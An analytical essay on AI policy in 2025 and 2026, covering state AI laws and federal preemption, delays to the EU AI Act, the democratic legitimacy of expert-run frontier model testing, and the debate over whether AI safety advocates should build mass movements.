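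On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stricter. Strictness is hard to judge for a law like New York's, which sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's but lacks California's whistleblower protections.

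By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules, and the courts had not ruled on the legal theories behind Trump's order. The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force will absorb its "prior AI Task Force", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The prior task force is probably the one created in January. It is unclear what the new one plans to do about state laws.

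States have kept passing AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a panel in December, a Utah legislator and the director of EPIC doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

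### Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act has survived, but its central duties keep being postponed. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Officials, companies and organised groups did most of the work on it. Campaigners against facial recognition in public places tried to involve citizens directly with a petition, but it collected fewer than 100,000 of the million signatures needed to require a formal response from the European Commission.

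The act's strictest duties for companies concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and were to apply from 2 August 2026. European companies called for a pause, and standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties for hiring, lending and similar uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

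This is a delay, made partly for practical reasons, but it gave companies sixteen months to ask for further changes. The act's bans on practices such as social scoring, in effect since February 2025, remain, as do its duties on developers of general-purpose models. The same Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. European lawmakers therefore postponed rules that few voters had heard of while tightening rules against an abuse that most people understand. The courts' refusal to block Minnesota's ban and the Senate's concern for children in 2025 fit the same pattern, though none of these cases shows that public pressure caused the result.

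Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law, so it can't show whether legislation lasts longer than executive orders. The government introduced it in June 2022 inside a larger privacy bill, after little public consultation, and left much of its detail to later regulations. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee. While it sat there, Biden signed his executive order, and agencies spent over a year carrying it out. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which killed the bill. His Liberal party won the next election, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would not bring the act back wholesale.

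### Did the legislative vote help?

The table leaves out SB 1047 and the Canadian bill, which never became law.

| Law | Organised support | What happened to it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Advocacy groups, one major AI company | Diluted before passage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Advocacy groups, some parents | Diluted after passage | Starts January 2027 |
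| Illinois SB 315 | Advocacy groups | Nothing yet | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Consumer and civil rights groups | Delayed, not enforced, then repealed | Narrower law starts January 2027 |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Broad sympathy | Survived two requests to block it | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Advocacy groups | High-risk duties delayed | Partly in force |

Statutes have had an advantage over executive orders. Trump ended Biden's order with one signature, but a year after he signed an order against state AI laws, no court had struck one down because of it. He helped push Colorado to rewrite its AI law, but the state's legislators had to vote for the change, and they kept part of the law. Some of this advantage comes from federalism, though. A president cannot revoke a governor's executive order either, so both the states' independence and the need for a legislative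 vote protected these laws.

The comparison also makes the statutes look more durable than they may be, because none of the state laws has yet faced a new government from the opposing party, as Biden's order did. Democrats controlled California, New York and Colorado throughout, and their own governors vetoed, rewrote or replaced the strongest measures, usually before companies had to comply. If Trump had inherited a federal version of SB 53, he might have left it alone or persuaded Congress to repeal it, and we can't tell from the state laws which he would have done.

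There is even less evidence that statutes last longer when the public mobilizes for them, since no mass movement demanded any of the frontier AI laws. SB 1047 had the most energetic campaign and was vetoed, and New York dropped its audits despite the parents' letter. The moratorium vote is the best evidence that mobilization helps, but state officials led that effort and had their own powers at stake. The bans on fake sexual images have done well, but they are also easier to write and cost most companies nothing, so their popularity may not be the reason.

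Six laws are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not representative. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most attracted little controversy, and some may last for decades because nobody thinks about them, as Freitas-Groff found with referendums. The six here are famous partly because someone attacked them. They are also very new. The New York, Illinois and revised Colorado laws take effect on 1 January 2027, when companies will first have to comply with them and officials will first decide how strictly to enforce them.

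## Is AI policy made by experts and executives democratically legitimate?

Elected legislators voted on the state AI laws, which gives even the diluted ones a democratic claim to bind people. Legislators did not vote on the federal agreements for testing frontier models, which officials at the testing centre now called CAISI negotiated with the companies. Whether this is a democratic defect depends on what gives a policy the right to bind people, and theorists of democracy disagree about that.

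### Two ways to justify a testing agreement

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) treats a decision as legitimate if people have a moral duty to accept it even when they dislike it. He finds two arguments for such a duty in Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Under input legitimacy, citizens should comply because the decision came from preferences they expressed. Under output legitimacy, they should comply because the decision serves their common interest by dealing with problems they cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation.

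Suppose a company gives CAISSI an unreleased model, testers find that it can break into a common type of server, and the company strengthens its safeguards before release. Voters had some input because they elected the president who appointed the officials in charge. But they had no chance to say whether testing should be voluntary or which dangers testers should look for, and most have never heard of the centre.

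The government's decision to make testing voluntary needs a justification because it lets a company refuse testing and release its model anyway, which affects everyone. A defender could reply that a voluntary agreement needs little justification, since Scharpf is concerned with decisions that bind people and cites the Roman maxim that someone who has consented to a thing cannot complain of being wronged by it. That maxim applies to the company, but the people who would suffer if testers missed something did not consent.

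The agreement does better on output legitimacy. Hospitals can't test every new model for its ability to attack hospitals, and companies have little reason to do it on their behalf. But besides good results, Scharpf wants courts, public debate and accountability to voters, so that officials use their power for the common interest rather than for themselves or groups they favour. Since the centre stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, outsiders have had no good way to tell whether the testing works.

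Schmidt (2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how open and accountable the process is that turns public input into policy results. She has argued that a good process cannot make up for missing participation or bad results, but a bad process can discredit both participation and results. The testing agreements are weakest on throughput legitimacy, and publishing more about them would be a fairly easy way to improve it.

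Scharpf worried mainly about decisions whose effects cross borders. High German interest rates could put French workers out of a job, though no French voter had any say over the German central bank. American AI policy has the same problem on a larger scale. A bank in Brazil may be attacked with a model that only American officials tested, and even a statute that Congress passed after large demonstrations in Washington would have no input legitimacy in Brazil. People outside the United States can judge the policy only by whether it protects them.

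### The case for leaving it to experts

Voters do not decide which medicines are safe, and few people think this makes drug regulation undemocratic. Elected legislators created the regulator and can change its powers. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, developed this argument into a theory in the 1990s. He argued that politicians make unreliable promises because they face an election every few years. A minister who has promised low inflation will be tempted to loosen the budget before a vote. If she hands the decision to an independent regulator, businesses and citizens have more reason to believe the promise.

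Majone thought independent regulators could legitimately make only certain policies. They could correct market failures, where a good rule can leave almost everyone better off, but he thought elected majorities should decide policies that take from one group to give to another. He also wanted regulators to have clear goals set by statute, give reasons for their decisions and answer to the courts.

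Majone's theory applies well to testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, since almost everyone gains if it cannot, but poorly to choosing "trusted partners", because officials must favour some companies over others. Trump's June 2026 order gives officials a part in both. CAISSI also lacks the independence that Majone's argument depends on. The White House forced out one of its directors after four days, so CAISSI's promises are no more credible than the president's.

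Others defend expert control of AI policy because of what experts know. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out this case before arguing for a mixture of expert and public control. According to this argument, researchers establish scientific facts by evidence, not by vote, the public hears exaggerated fears and hopes about AI, and the technology moves faster than democratic debate. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' judgment took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns.

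The example shows the limits of the argument. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but they had no special knowledge of how many lost weeks of school that was worth, and in democracies elected governments generally made the decision. The point about speed is stronger, because no legislature could hold a useful vote on every new model. But a legislature could vote once to create a body that makes such decisions, as Congress did for medicines.

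In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the demand for broader participation rests on weak grounds because it does not respond to a real need for legitimation. He also argues that such participation would duplicate democracies' existing governing institutions, use up resources in ways that create new injustices, and do little about the injustices that prompted the demand. If a city held a public meeting about every algorithm it bought, for instance, retired homeowners would be more likely to attend than parents working evening shifts.

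Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues reply in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) that many sceptical arguments of this kind are misconceptions, and they list eight. The dispute matters less for frontier AI than it might seem, because requiring companies to test models, or letting them skip testing, is an exercise of government power, which plainly needs justifying. Himmelreich himself wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and an unpublished testing framework would be hard to defend by that standard.

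### Guardians and blind trust

Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, used the term "guardianship" for government by a minority that claims superior knowledge and virtue, an idea that goes back to Plato. His main modern example, in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, was nuclear strategy, which a small number of officials and advisers had decided with little public debate, even though millions of lives depended on it.

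Dahl accepted that experts knew far more than citizens about warheads and missiles. But he argued that deciding what to do with them also takes moral judgment, including about how much risk is acceptable and what is worth risking, and that technical training does not make anyone better at that. He also thought that people with unchecked power tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's.

Testing a frontier model involves the same two kinds of judgment. Suppose testers find that a new model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on the power grid from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but would also help doctors diagnose rare diseases. The testers are the right people to make those estimates, but they have no more authority than a nurse or an electrician to decide whether the diagnoses are worth the extra risk. The classified test in Trump's June 2026 order hides part of that decision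 in what looks like a technical threshold.

This argument supports political control of experts, but not necessarily mass participation. Elected officials could publicly set the acceptable level of risk and let testers apply it.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont sets a more demanding standard in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that citizens needn't make or agree with every decision, but they should be able to see the laws they live under as ones they could reasonably endorse, and to contest those they can't. She objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to people they can't control. Someone who takes an approved medicine also relies on experts, but the regulator publishes its reasons, and doctors, journalists and judges can challenge them.

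By this standard Biden's order was better than the policies that replaced it, even though officials and organised groups wrote it. Anyone could read the computing threshold and argue that it was too high, and the Commerce Department asked for public comments on its reporting rule. Nobody outside the government and the companies can scrutinise the framework of August 2026 in this way. Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because publishing it might help hackers and let developers train models to score just below the cutoff. That case does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as what companies promised and what happens when a model fails.

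Lafont also argues that shortcuts do not work in the long run, because a community cannot get ahead of its own members' beliefs. The referendums that Freitas-Groff studied only partly support this. An obscure rule can apparently stay in force for a long time without citizens' endorsement, though Lafont would say that its survival does not justify it.

### Who was missing in Brussels

Critics of the EU's AI Act complain, more concretely, that its drafters heard too little from people whom AI systems had already harmed. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) begins with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused her and ordered her to repay €30,000. She had to rely on food banks and faced eviction. The Dutch data protection regulator later found that the system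 had illegally used people's nationality.

Alrawi argues that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the act's language while ordinary citizens and small nonprofits could barely take part. He wants member states to hold local public forums before adopting plans to carry out the act, and to make a particular effort to reach migrants and people on low incomes.

He overstates how closed the process was. The European Commission counted 1,215 responses to its 2020 consultation on AI, including 406 from individuals and 160 from civil society groups, and the directly elected European Parliament later approved the act by a large majority. But answering a consultation takes time, confidence and knowing that it exists, while a company that employs lobbyists can follow a bill for three years. Someone in Manuputty's position probably would not have known that officials in Brussels were writing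 rules about systems like the one behind the accusation against her.

Later changes to the act strengthen his complaint. The act lists systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, so the 2026 delay postponed the duties for those systems too.

### Did voters authorise any of it?

Politicians often skip these arguments and claim that winning an election gave them a mandate. Dahl thought such claims were usually false. In a 1988 lecture, published as *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, he traced the idea of a presidential mandate to Andrew Jackson, who treated his re-election in 1832 as approval of his campaign against the national bank. Woodrow Wilson later argued that only the president speaks for the whole nation.

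An election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the most voters put first. To claim a mandate, a president must also assume that a clear majority chose him because of his policies and wants him to carry them out. Ballots don't record this, but surveys might, and Dahl drew on the political scientist Stanley Kelley's analysis of them. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won by landslides and had policies that large majorities supported, yet no more than 21% of respondents named any of those policies as a reason for liking the candidate or his party.

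The Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order would almost certainly do worse on Kelley's test, because inflation and immigration dominated the campaign. Trump also won just under half of the popular vote.

A Los Angeles Times column (2024) describes a more generous theory, which the political scientist Julia Azari calls the "responsible party" mandate. Voters may expect a government to deliver whatever its candidate explicitly promised, whether or not the promise won any votes, because they could have read it and they chose the party that made it. Under this theory, Trump had a mandate to revoke the order, and Biden had none to issue it. The theory does not support Trump's own AI policies of 2026, because the platform did not mention a classified test, a 30-day review or an accord with six companies.

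Kelley's account of mandates also holds that, except in emergencies, governments should not make major changes that voters have had no chance to consider at an election. Applied strictly, this rule would have stopped Biden from acting on frontier models at all, and Trump from responding to Mythos unless it was an emergency. Trump's government had some reason to think it was, but the rule would hardly restrict officials who can declare an emergency whenever a new model appears. The theory relies on voters approving policies every four years, which does not fit well with technology that changes every few months.

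Dahl held that an election gives a president only the right to try to get his policies adopted by constitutional means, and gives members of Congress the same right. On this view, Biden's AI order was legitimate if the Defense Production Act allowed it, which no court ever decided. Trump's repeal was legitimate because a president may revoke an executive order. Neither president could claim to know what the people wanted on AI, and Dahl thought that presidents who make such claims weaken Congress. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is a fair example of Dahl's concern, since Trump signed it after Congress had refused to pass the same policy.

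### What the public thinks of presidents who act alone

People may care how a policy came about even if they never voted on it. Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, tested this with about 1,700 American adults. Respondents read about three invented presidential candidates, identified only by surname. One wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, another wanted to cut corporate taxes, and the third wanted to send more troops to Eastern Europe. The researchers randomly told some respondents that the candidates would act without Congress, told others that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, and told a third group only what the candidates wanted. The table shows how much lower respondents rated candidates who planned to act alone than those who planned to pass a bill.

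| Candidate's policy | Support for the candidate | Approval of how he handled the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | 12 points lower | 19 points lower |
| Corporate tax cuts | 9 points lower | 12 points lower |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | 3 points lower (may be chance) | 6 points lower |

Respondents were also less likely to think that a candidate who acted alone respected the rule of law, with a gap of at least 16 points in every comparison. The penalty tended to be largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. Reeves and Rogowski suggest that supporters may want a law because they know the next president can undo an order. If so, some voters link legitimacy and durability.

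These candidates were invented and had no parties, unlike real presidents. *Executive Power in Crisis*, a similar experiment with more than 8,000 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic, found no evidence that people judged a policy differently if the president imposed it alone, while party and ideology consistently predicted their opinions. This study was larger and closer to ordinary politics. Reeves and Rogowski argue that studies of real orders miss the penalty because presidents avoid acting alone where the public would punish them. That could explain why those studies find little, but it explains the pandemic experiment less well.

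Americans seem to dislike the general idea of presidents acting alone. *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2016) found low and stable support for it in four national surveys between 2013 and 2015. Support rose when the question involved national security or a Congress that had failed to act. Both conditions applied to the AI order of June 2026, so it probably lost Trump little support, though none of these studies asked about AI.

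Even a large penalty would answer only part of the question, because surveys measure whether people regard a policy as legitimate, and people can be wrong in either direction. They may approve when a popular president breaks the law, or object to a lawful order.

### Who pays for the experts?

The argument for expert policy assumes that officials choose experts for what they know. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND drew criticism two months later. Critics of the Horizon fellowships said the fellows were turning lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, towards speculative catastrophes. They also feared that licensing rules would protect the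 leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon has said that it is nonpartisan and that its fellows work under the direction of their host offices. Its defenders can also argue that without outside money, lawmakers would depend more on lobbyists, because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to compete for AI specialists. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

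These replies are good reasons to have fellows, but weaker reasons to let a foundation or a chipmaker pay them. A senator can ignore her fellow's advice, and she is accountable to voters for what she does, but she may not notice which subjects never reach her because nobody funded a specialist in them. In 2023, there were plenty of experts on discrimination in welfare systems, but much less money behind them. The simplest remedy is for Congress to pay for its own advisers, which would cost very little relative to the federal budget.

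The other side has since made accusations of capture too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it. Both sides have relied on access that ordinary citizens lack. Sacks's phone call to Trump in May 2026 was harder to trace than a fellowship listed on a website.

Leicht, who favours compromise among insiders, sees the money as a strength. He argues that people who want AI regulation, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry, have a well-funded network and an established presence in Washington, so they can bargain without a movement. He is probably right about their bargaining position, but a deal between two sets of wealthy donors represents the public only if one set happens to want what the public wants.

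### Keeping quiet about a question of survival

Leicht advises keeping delicate questions away from public attention, mainly on strategic grounds. Besides advising against campaigning on them, he suggests that industry and safety advocates could use their political spending, perhaps together, to discourage politicians from raising such issues at all. He wants officials to have until at least the next presidential election before the public judges their record, and compares this to cleaning up a room before the sovereign comes to check.

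Leicht's position draws on an old tradition. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment and would not simply follow their opinions. But Burke said so in public, and the voters could see how he used his judgment. By 1780 he had offended so many of them that he withdrew from the contest for his seat. Leicht's plan would use money to keep voters from hearing as much about the decisions they might judge. Political scientists have long regarded keeping an issue off the agenda as a form of power in its own right, as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962.

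Some campaigners object more angrily that if AI might kill everyone, a small group in San Francisco has no business deciding which parents get to hear about it. Leicht replies that he has never told anyone to stay out of the debate, that he considers democratic engagement important, and that he objects only to deliberately building a popular movement. His reply addresses the charge that he wants to silence people who already care, but not the concern about people who would care if someone told them.

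The risk of extinction also weakens the idea that voters can judge a policy afterwards. The next government can repeal a bad tax law, and the people it harmed can still vote. After extinction, no voters would be left to remove the officials responsible. The larger and less reversible the possible harm, the stronger the case for asking people beforehand. Leicht could fairly reply that asking people does not make them safe, and that they could vote for a reckless or useless policy. But that defends his plan by its results, and he would still owe the public an explanation of why it was not consulted.

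The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, would make public consent a condition of developing superintelligence, defined by the institute as AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the first signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. Signing an online statement is a very light form of public mobilization, but the signatories include people who agree on little else.

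In Scharpf's terms, the statement requires both output legitimacy from scientists and input legitimacy from the public. It would forbid a safe superintelligence that people did not want, or a popular one that scientists thought was dangerous.

The statement does not explain how anyone would know that the public had agreed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the 95% includes everyone who was unsure or chose another answer.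 Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission and said that the institute had done so, but its poll covered only Americans.

If a poll is enough to show public buy-in, companies could claim it after a single favorable survey, perhaps in the month after an AI system cures a disease. If buy-in requires a referendum or an act of Congress, the institute's poll cannot show that the public has agreed to the ban. Supporters can defend requiring stronger evidence to lift the ban than to impose it by arguing that a government can reverse a mistaken ban, while nobody could take back an uncontrollable superintelligence. But a long ban would also do irreversible harm to people who die of illnesses that superintelligence might have cured.

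## Should safety advocates seek mass support, or does mass politics distort technical policy?

Campaigners for strict AI rules disagree about whether a mass movement would help them. Some think politicians will keep ignoring them without a movement. Others think it would demand the wrong rules and discredit the people negotiating for better ones.

### Why some advocates want a movement

Leicht opposes a mass movement, but his *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) is one of the clearest accounts of why advocates might need one. It explains why the methods of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew little about AI and admitted it, so an expert could brief them and recommend safety measures along the way. Rishi Sunak met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before he set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and an aide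 could learn with one search which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Experts had become lobbyists like any others, and politicians could ask what they themselves would gain by agreeing.

Leicht argued that safety advocates would gain very little from seeking mass support. People approved of safety rules when pollsters asked, but left them out when they listed their priorities. Neither party had adopted the cause. Republicans saw safety policy as a Democratic project, while Democrats had not campaigned on Biden's AI record and hardly protested when Trump reversed it. So safety policy suffered when Republicans won and was unlikely to return when Democrats won.

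Supporters of a mass movement want to change politicians' incentives. An expert can tell a senator that a bill is wise, but organised voters can also threaten to vote her out if she opposes it. Outside pressure can also help insiders. A company facing protests has a reason to look cooperative, which can help testers get access to its models. Animal welfare groups divide the work this way. The Humane League has campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute praised Tyson's investment in meat grown from cells.

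McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and need allies with power of their own. He would look for them among people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks all these worries arise because a few investors and executives make decisions that nobody else can check.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the main obstacle is that people have not heard the case. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he describes four steps (getting attention, informing people, persuading them and giving them something to do) and says persuasion is the easiest, because people already care about staying alive. He blames safety organisations for avoiding the word "extinction" to look respectable. By February 2026, ControlAI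 had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

By May the total was 125 signatures (lgonza, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 2026). About three ControlAI staff had collected them in sixteen months, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already signed did so afterwards. Few of the eight other British campaigns in the comparison had recruited politicians as quickly. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the analysis, as they acknowledge, and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

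The signatures show that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, which many advisers had doubted. They are weaker evidence that politicians will act. About 46 signatories were MPs, 7% of the House of Commons. One critic looked up five of these MPs and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another distinguished between signing a general statement and voting for a law that would cost companies a lot of money.

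ControlAI's results also provide little evidence about mass support, because its staff won most of the signatures in private briefings. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits the emails with only five to ten signatures. ControlAI is using an insider strategy with a blunter message than usual. It does the same in Washington, where it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

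### Wide support, low priority

Both sides agree that most people like the idea of AI rules. In Britain, 89% want an independent regulator, 84% fear that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety, and only 15% think there is enough regulation already, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

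But AI looks like a lower priority when surveys ask people to rank problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and they rated AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and Britain's AI summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

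A poll can also overstate support for a drastic policy. The Sentience Institute found that almost half of American adults favoured banning factory farming, but when Rethink Priorities, another research group, repeated its questions, support was close to 15%. Support for AI rules is probably firmer, because most people eat meat, while few would lose anything they value if a company delayed its next model. Rethink Priorities also repeated a 2023 poll on pausing AI research and found 51% in favour, not far below the original 58% to 61%. Still, people who sincerely support a pause may never think about it again.

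### A demand that must keep changing

Leicht mainly objects that a movement cannot revise its demands as fast as the technology changes. His standard example is a fixed computing threshold. A limit on the original training run may miss improvements that companies make to a finished model by training it further or letting it compute for longer while it answers. The right rule also depends on how close Chinese models are to American ones. He compares this with Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand. Afterwards, the UK Independence Party, which had led the campaign, could not redirect that support to another cause.

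Experts themselves wrote fixed computing thresholds into AI policy. Biden's officials chose 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Both sets of drafters knew the figure would go out of date and gave officials the power to change it. A movement could defend a law like that without having an opinion on the number.

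A mass campaign won Britain's Climate Change Act, and experts and ministers later revised the law's numbers. Friends of the Earth started its Big Ask campaign in May 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. By lgonza's figures, 412 MPs signed a motion supporting the idea, the government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law in November 2008. The campaigners wanted annual emissions cuts, but ministers chose five-year budgets and created an expert committee to advise on them. Parliament raised the 2050 target from 60% to 80% before the bill passed, and to net zero in 2019. The law has outlasted several governments, though the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal it.

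The comparison helps Leicht in one way. Britain counts its emissions every year, so campaigners can tell whether climate policy is working, but AI safety has no such measure. Climate change was also a familiar issue by 2005, and the Conservatives were competing with Labour for environmentally minded voters. The British campaign to leave the EU is a less convincing example. Nigel Farage, a former leader of the UK Independence Party, led Reform UK to 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election, mainly on immigration. His supporters did move on together, but to an issue they already cared about.

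### What gets people to act

Leicht also fears that more popular causes would take over a safety movement. People who dislike large technology companies or worry about the environment would join, and leaders with no simple safety message would let these newcomers set the movement's direction.

The best evidence on what would lead people to join a movement comes from a message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Each theme had three messages of similar length. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. This method forces people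 to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best. The three messages about children also did well, with little difference among them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One message, about an AI therapist that had made a patient doubt reality, made the mental health average unusually low.

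The test measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether they then took political action, such as calling a senator. In the researchers' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The best-performing message may therefore recruit fewer activists than its score suggests. The scores are also relative, so the lowest-scoring message could still persuade many people. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to mobilize on AI, but their conclusion about extinction was unwelcome to many of their allies.

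These results support Leicht's prediction. A movement that chose its messages by this test would talk mostly about work and children, and members who joined to protect their jobs might accept a deal that protected jobs and ignored catastrophic risk. McCoy and his allies reply that the public already ranks existential risk last, so it will get on the agenda only through a larger coalition.

Leicht worries that jobs and electricity bills will crowd out concern about extinction, and the experiments sometimes thought to settle the question did not test this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Hoes and Gilardi found, with 10,800 British and American participants, that people who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about immediate harms. That answers critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination or job losses.

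### The data centre moratorium

Safety advocates found a popular ally in Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate on 25 March 2026. A month earlier, he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction risk from AI. According to its official title, the bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". His office called this a reasonable pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

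The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that would keep the ban in place until a later law expressly ended it. According to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, that law would have to require AI systems to be safe and effective, protect workers from losing their livelihoods, and prevent harm to electricity prices, local communities and the environment. Meanwhile, the bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections.

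Leicht calls the bill an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea, so incoherent that even people inclined to support it defended only the message it would send. He has a point about its effect on safety, because companies could go on training models in existing data centres and the bill's immediate restriction does not depend on what a model can do. The day after the ban began, a laboratory could train a system that helps people make biological weapons, while a company planning a data centre for customer service software would have to wait. Over several years, a shortage of computing power would slow dangerous development, but it would also slow harmless uses.

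Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the effort in the House, answer that a pause would give Congress time to understand the technology and protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). On this view the bill doesn't need to be precise, because a later law would set the detailed rules. The bill would also give companies that want no rules a strong reason to help write that law. Deadlock suits them now, but under the moratorium they could not expand until Congress acted.

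But the same pressure could produce a bad law. Once the ban began to cost companies billions, they would push for any statute that ended it, and many legislators would want the construction jobs back. The bill would list what the later law must contain, but one Congress cannot bind the next, so lawmakers could lift the ban in exchange for little more than cheaper electricity. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, had a different objection. He agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would be a surrender to China. The limits on exports would not stop China from building data centres with its own chips.

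The bill's supporters fit Leicht's account of capture fairly well. More than 230 organisations had asked Congress for a moratorium the previous December, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. The moratorium's most prominent advocate was Food & Water Watch, an environmental group concerned about the local effects of data centres. In March Sanders had listed human survival among the stakes. But when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her statement opened with immigration officers using AI to watch Americans, with sexual deepfakes and with data centres, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

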